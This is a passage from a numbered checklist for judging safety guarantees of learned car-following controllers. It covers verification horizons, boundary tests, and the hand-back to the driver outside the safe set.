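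4. Check the horizon. It must leave time for the lead car to draw the controller into trouble as well as for the final stop. Drawing FollowerStopper from 7.5 to 29 m/s at 2 m/s² and then braking takes about 12 s, which a five-second horizon would miss. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) avoids the problem by calculating until a fixed point shows that the result holds for all later times, though its lead car never changes speed.

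5. Look for tests near the boundary. A test that starts with 50 m to spare will succeed even if the computed boundary is wrong by 20 m. The most informative test starts at the shortest gap the guarantee allows, with the lead car braking at its assumed limit. Engineers can run it in simulation first, then on a track with a soft target.

6. Ask what happens outside the safe set. Nilsson and colleagues expect their system to alert the driver, through automatic emergency braking or other cues, and hand back control. Suppose it does so 12 m behind a lead car, with both at 30 m/s, just as the lead car starts to brake at 8 m/s². If nothing else applies the brakes, the cars collide after 1.7 s, and a driver who takes 1.5 s to react has barely touched the pedal.
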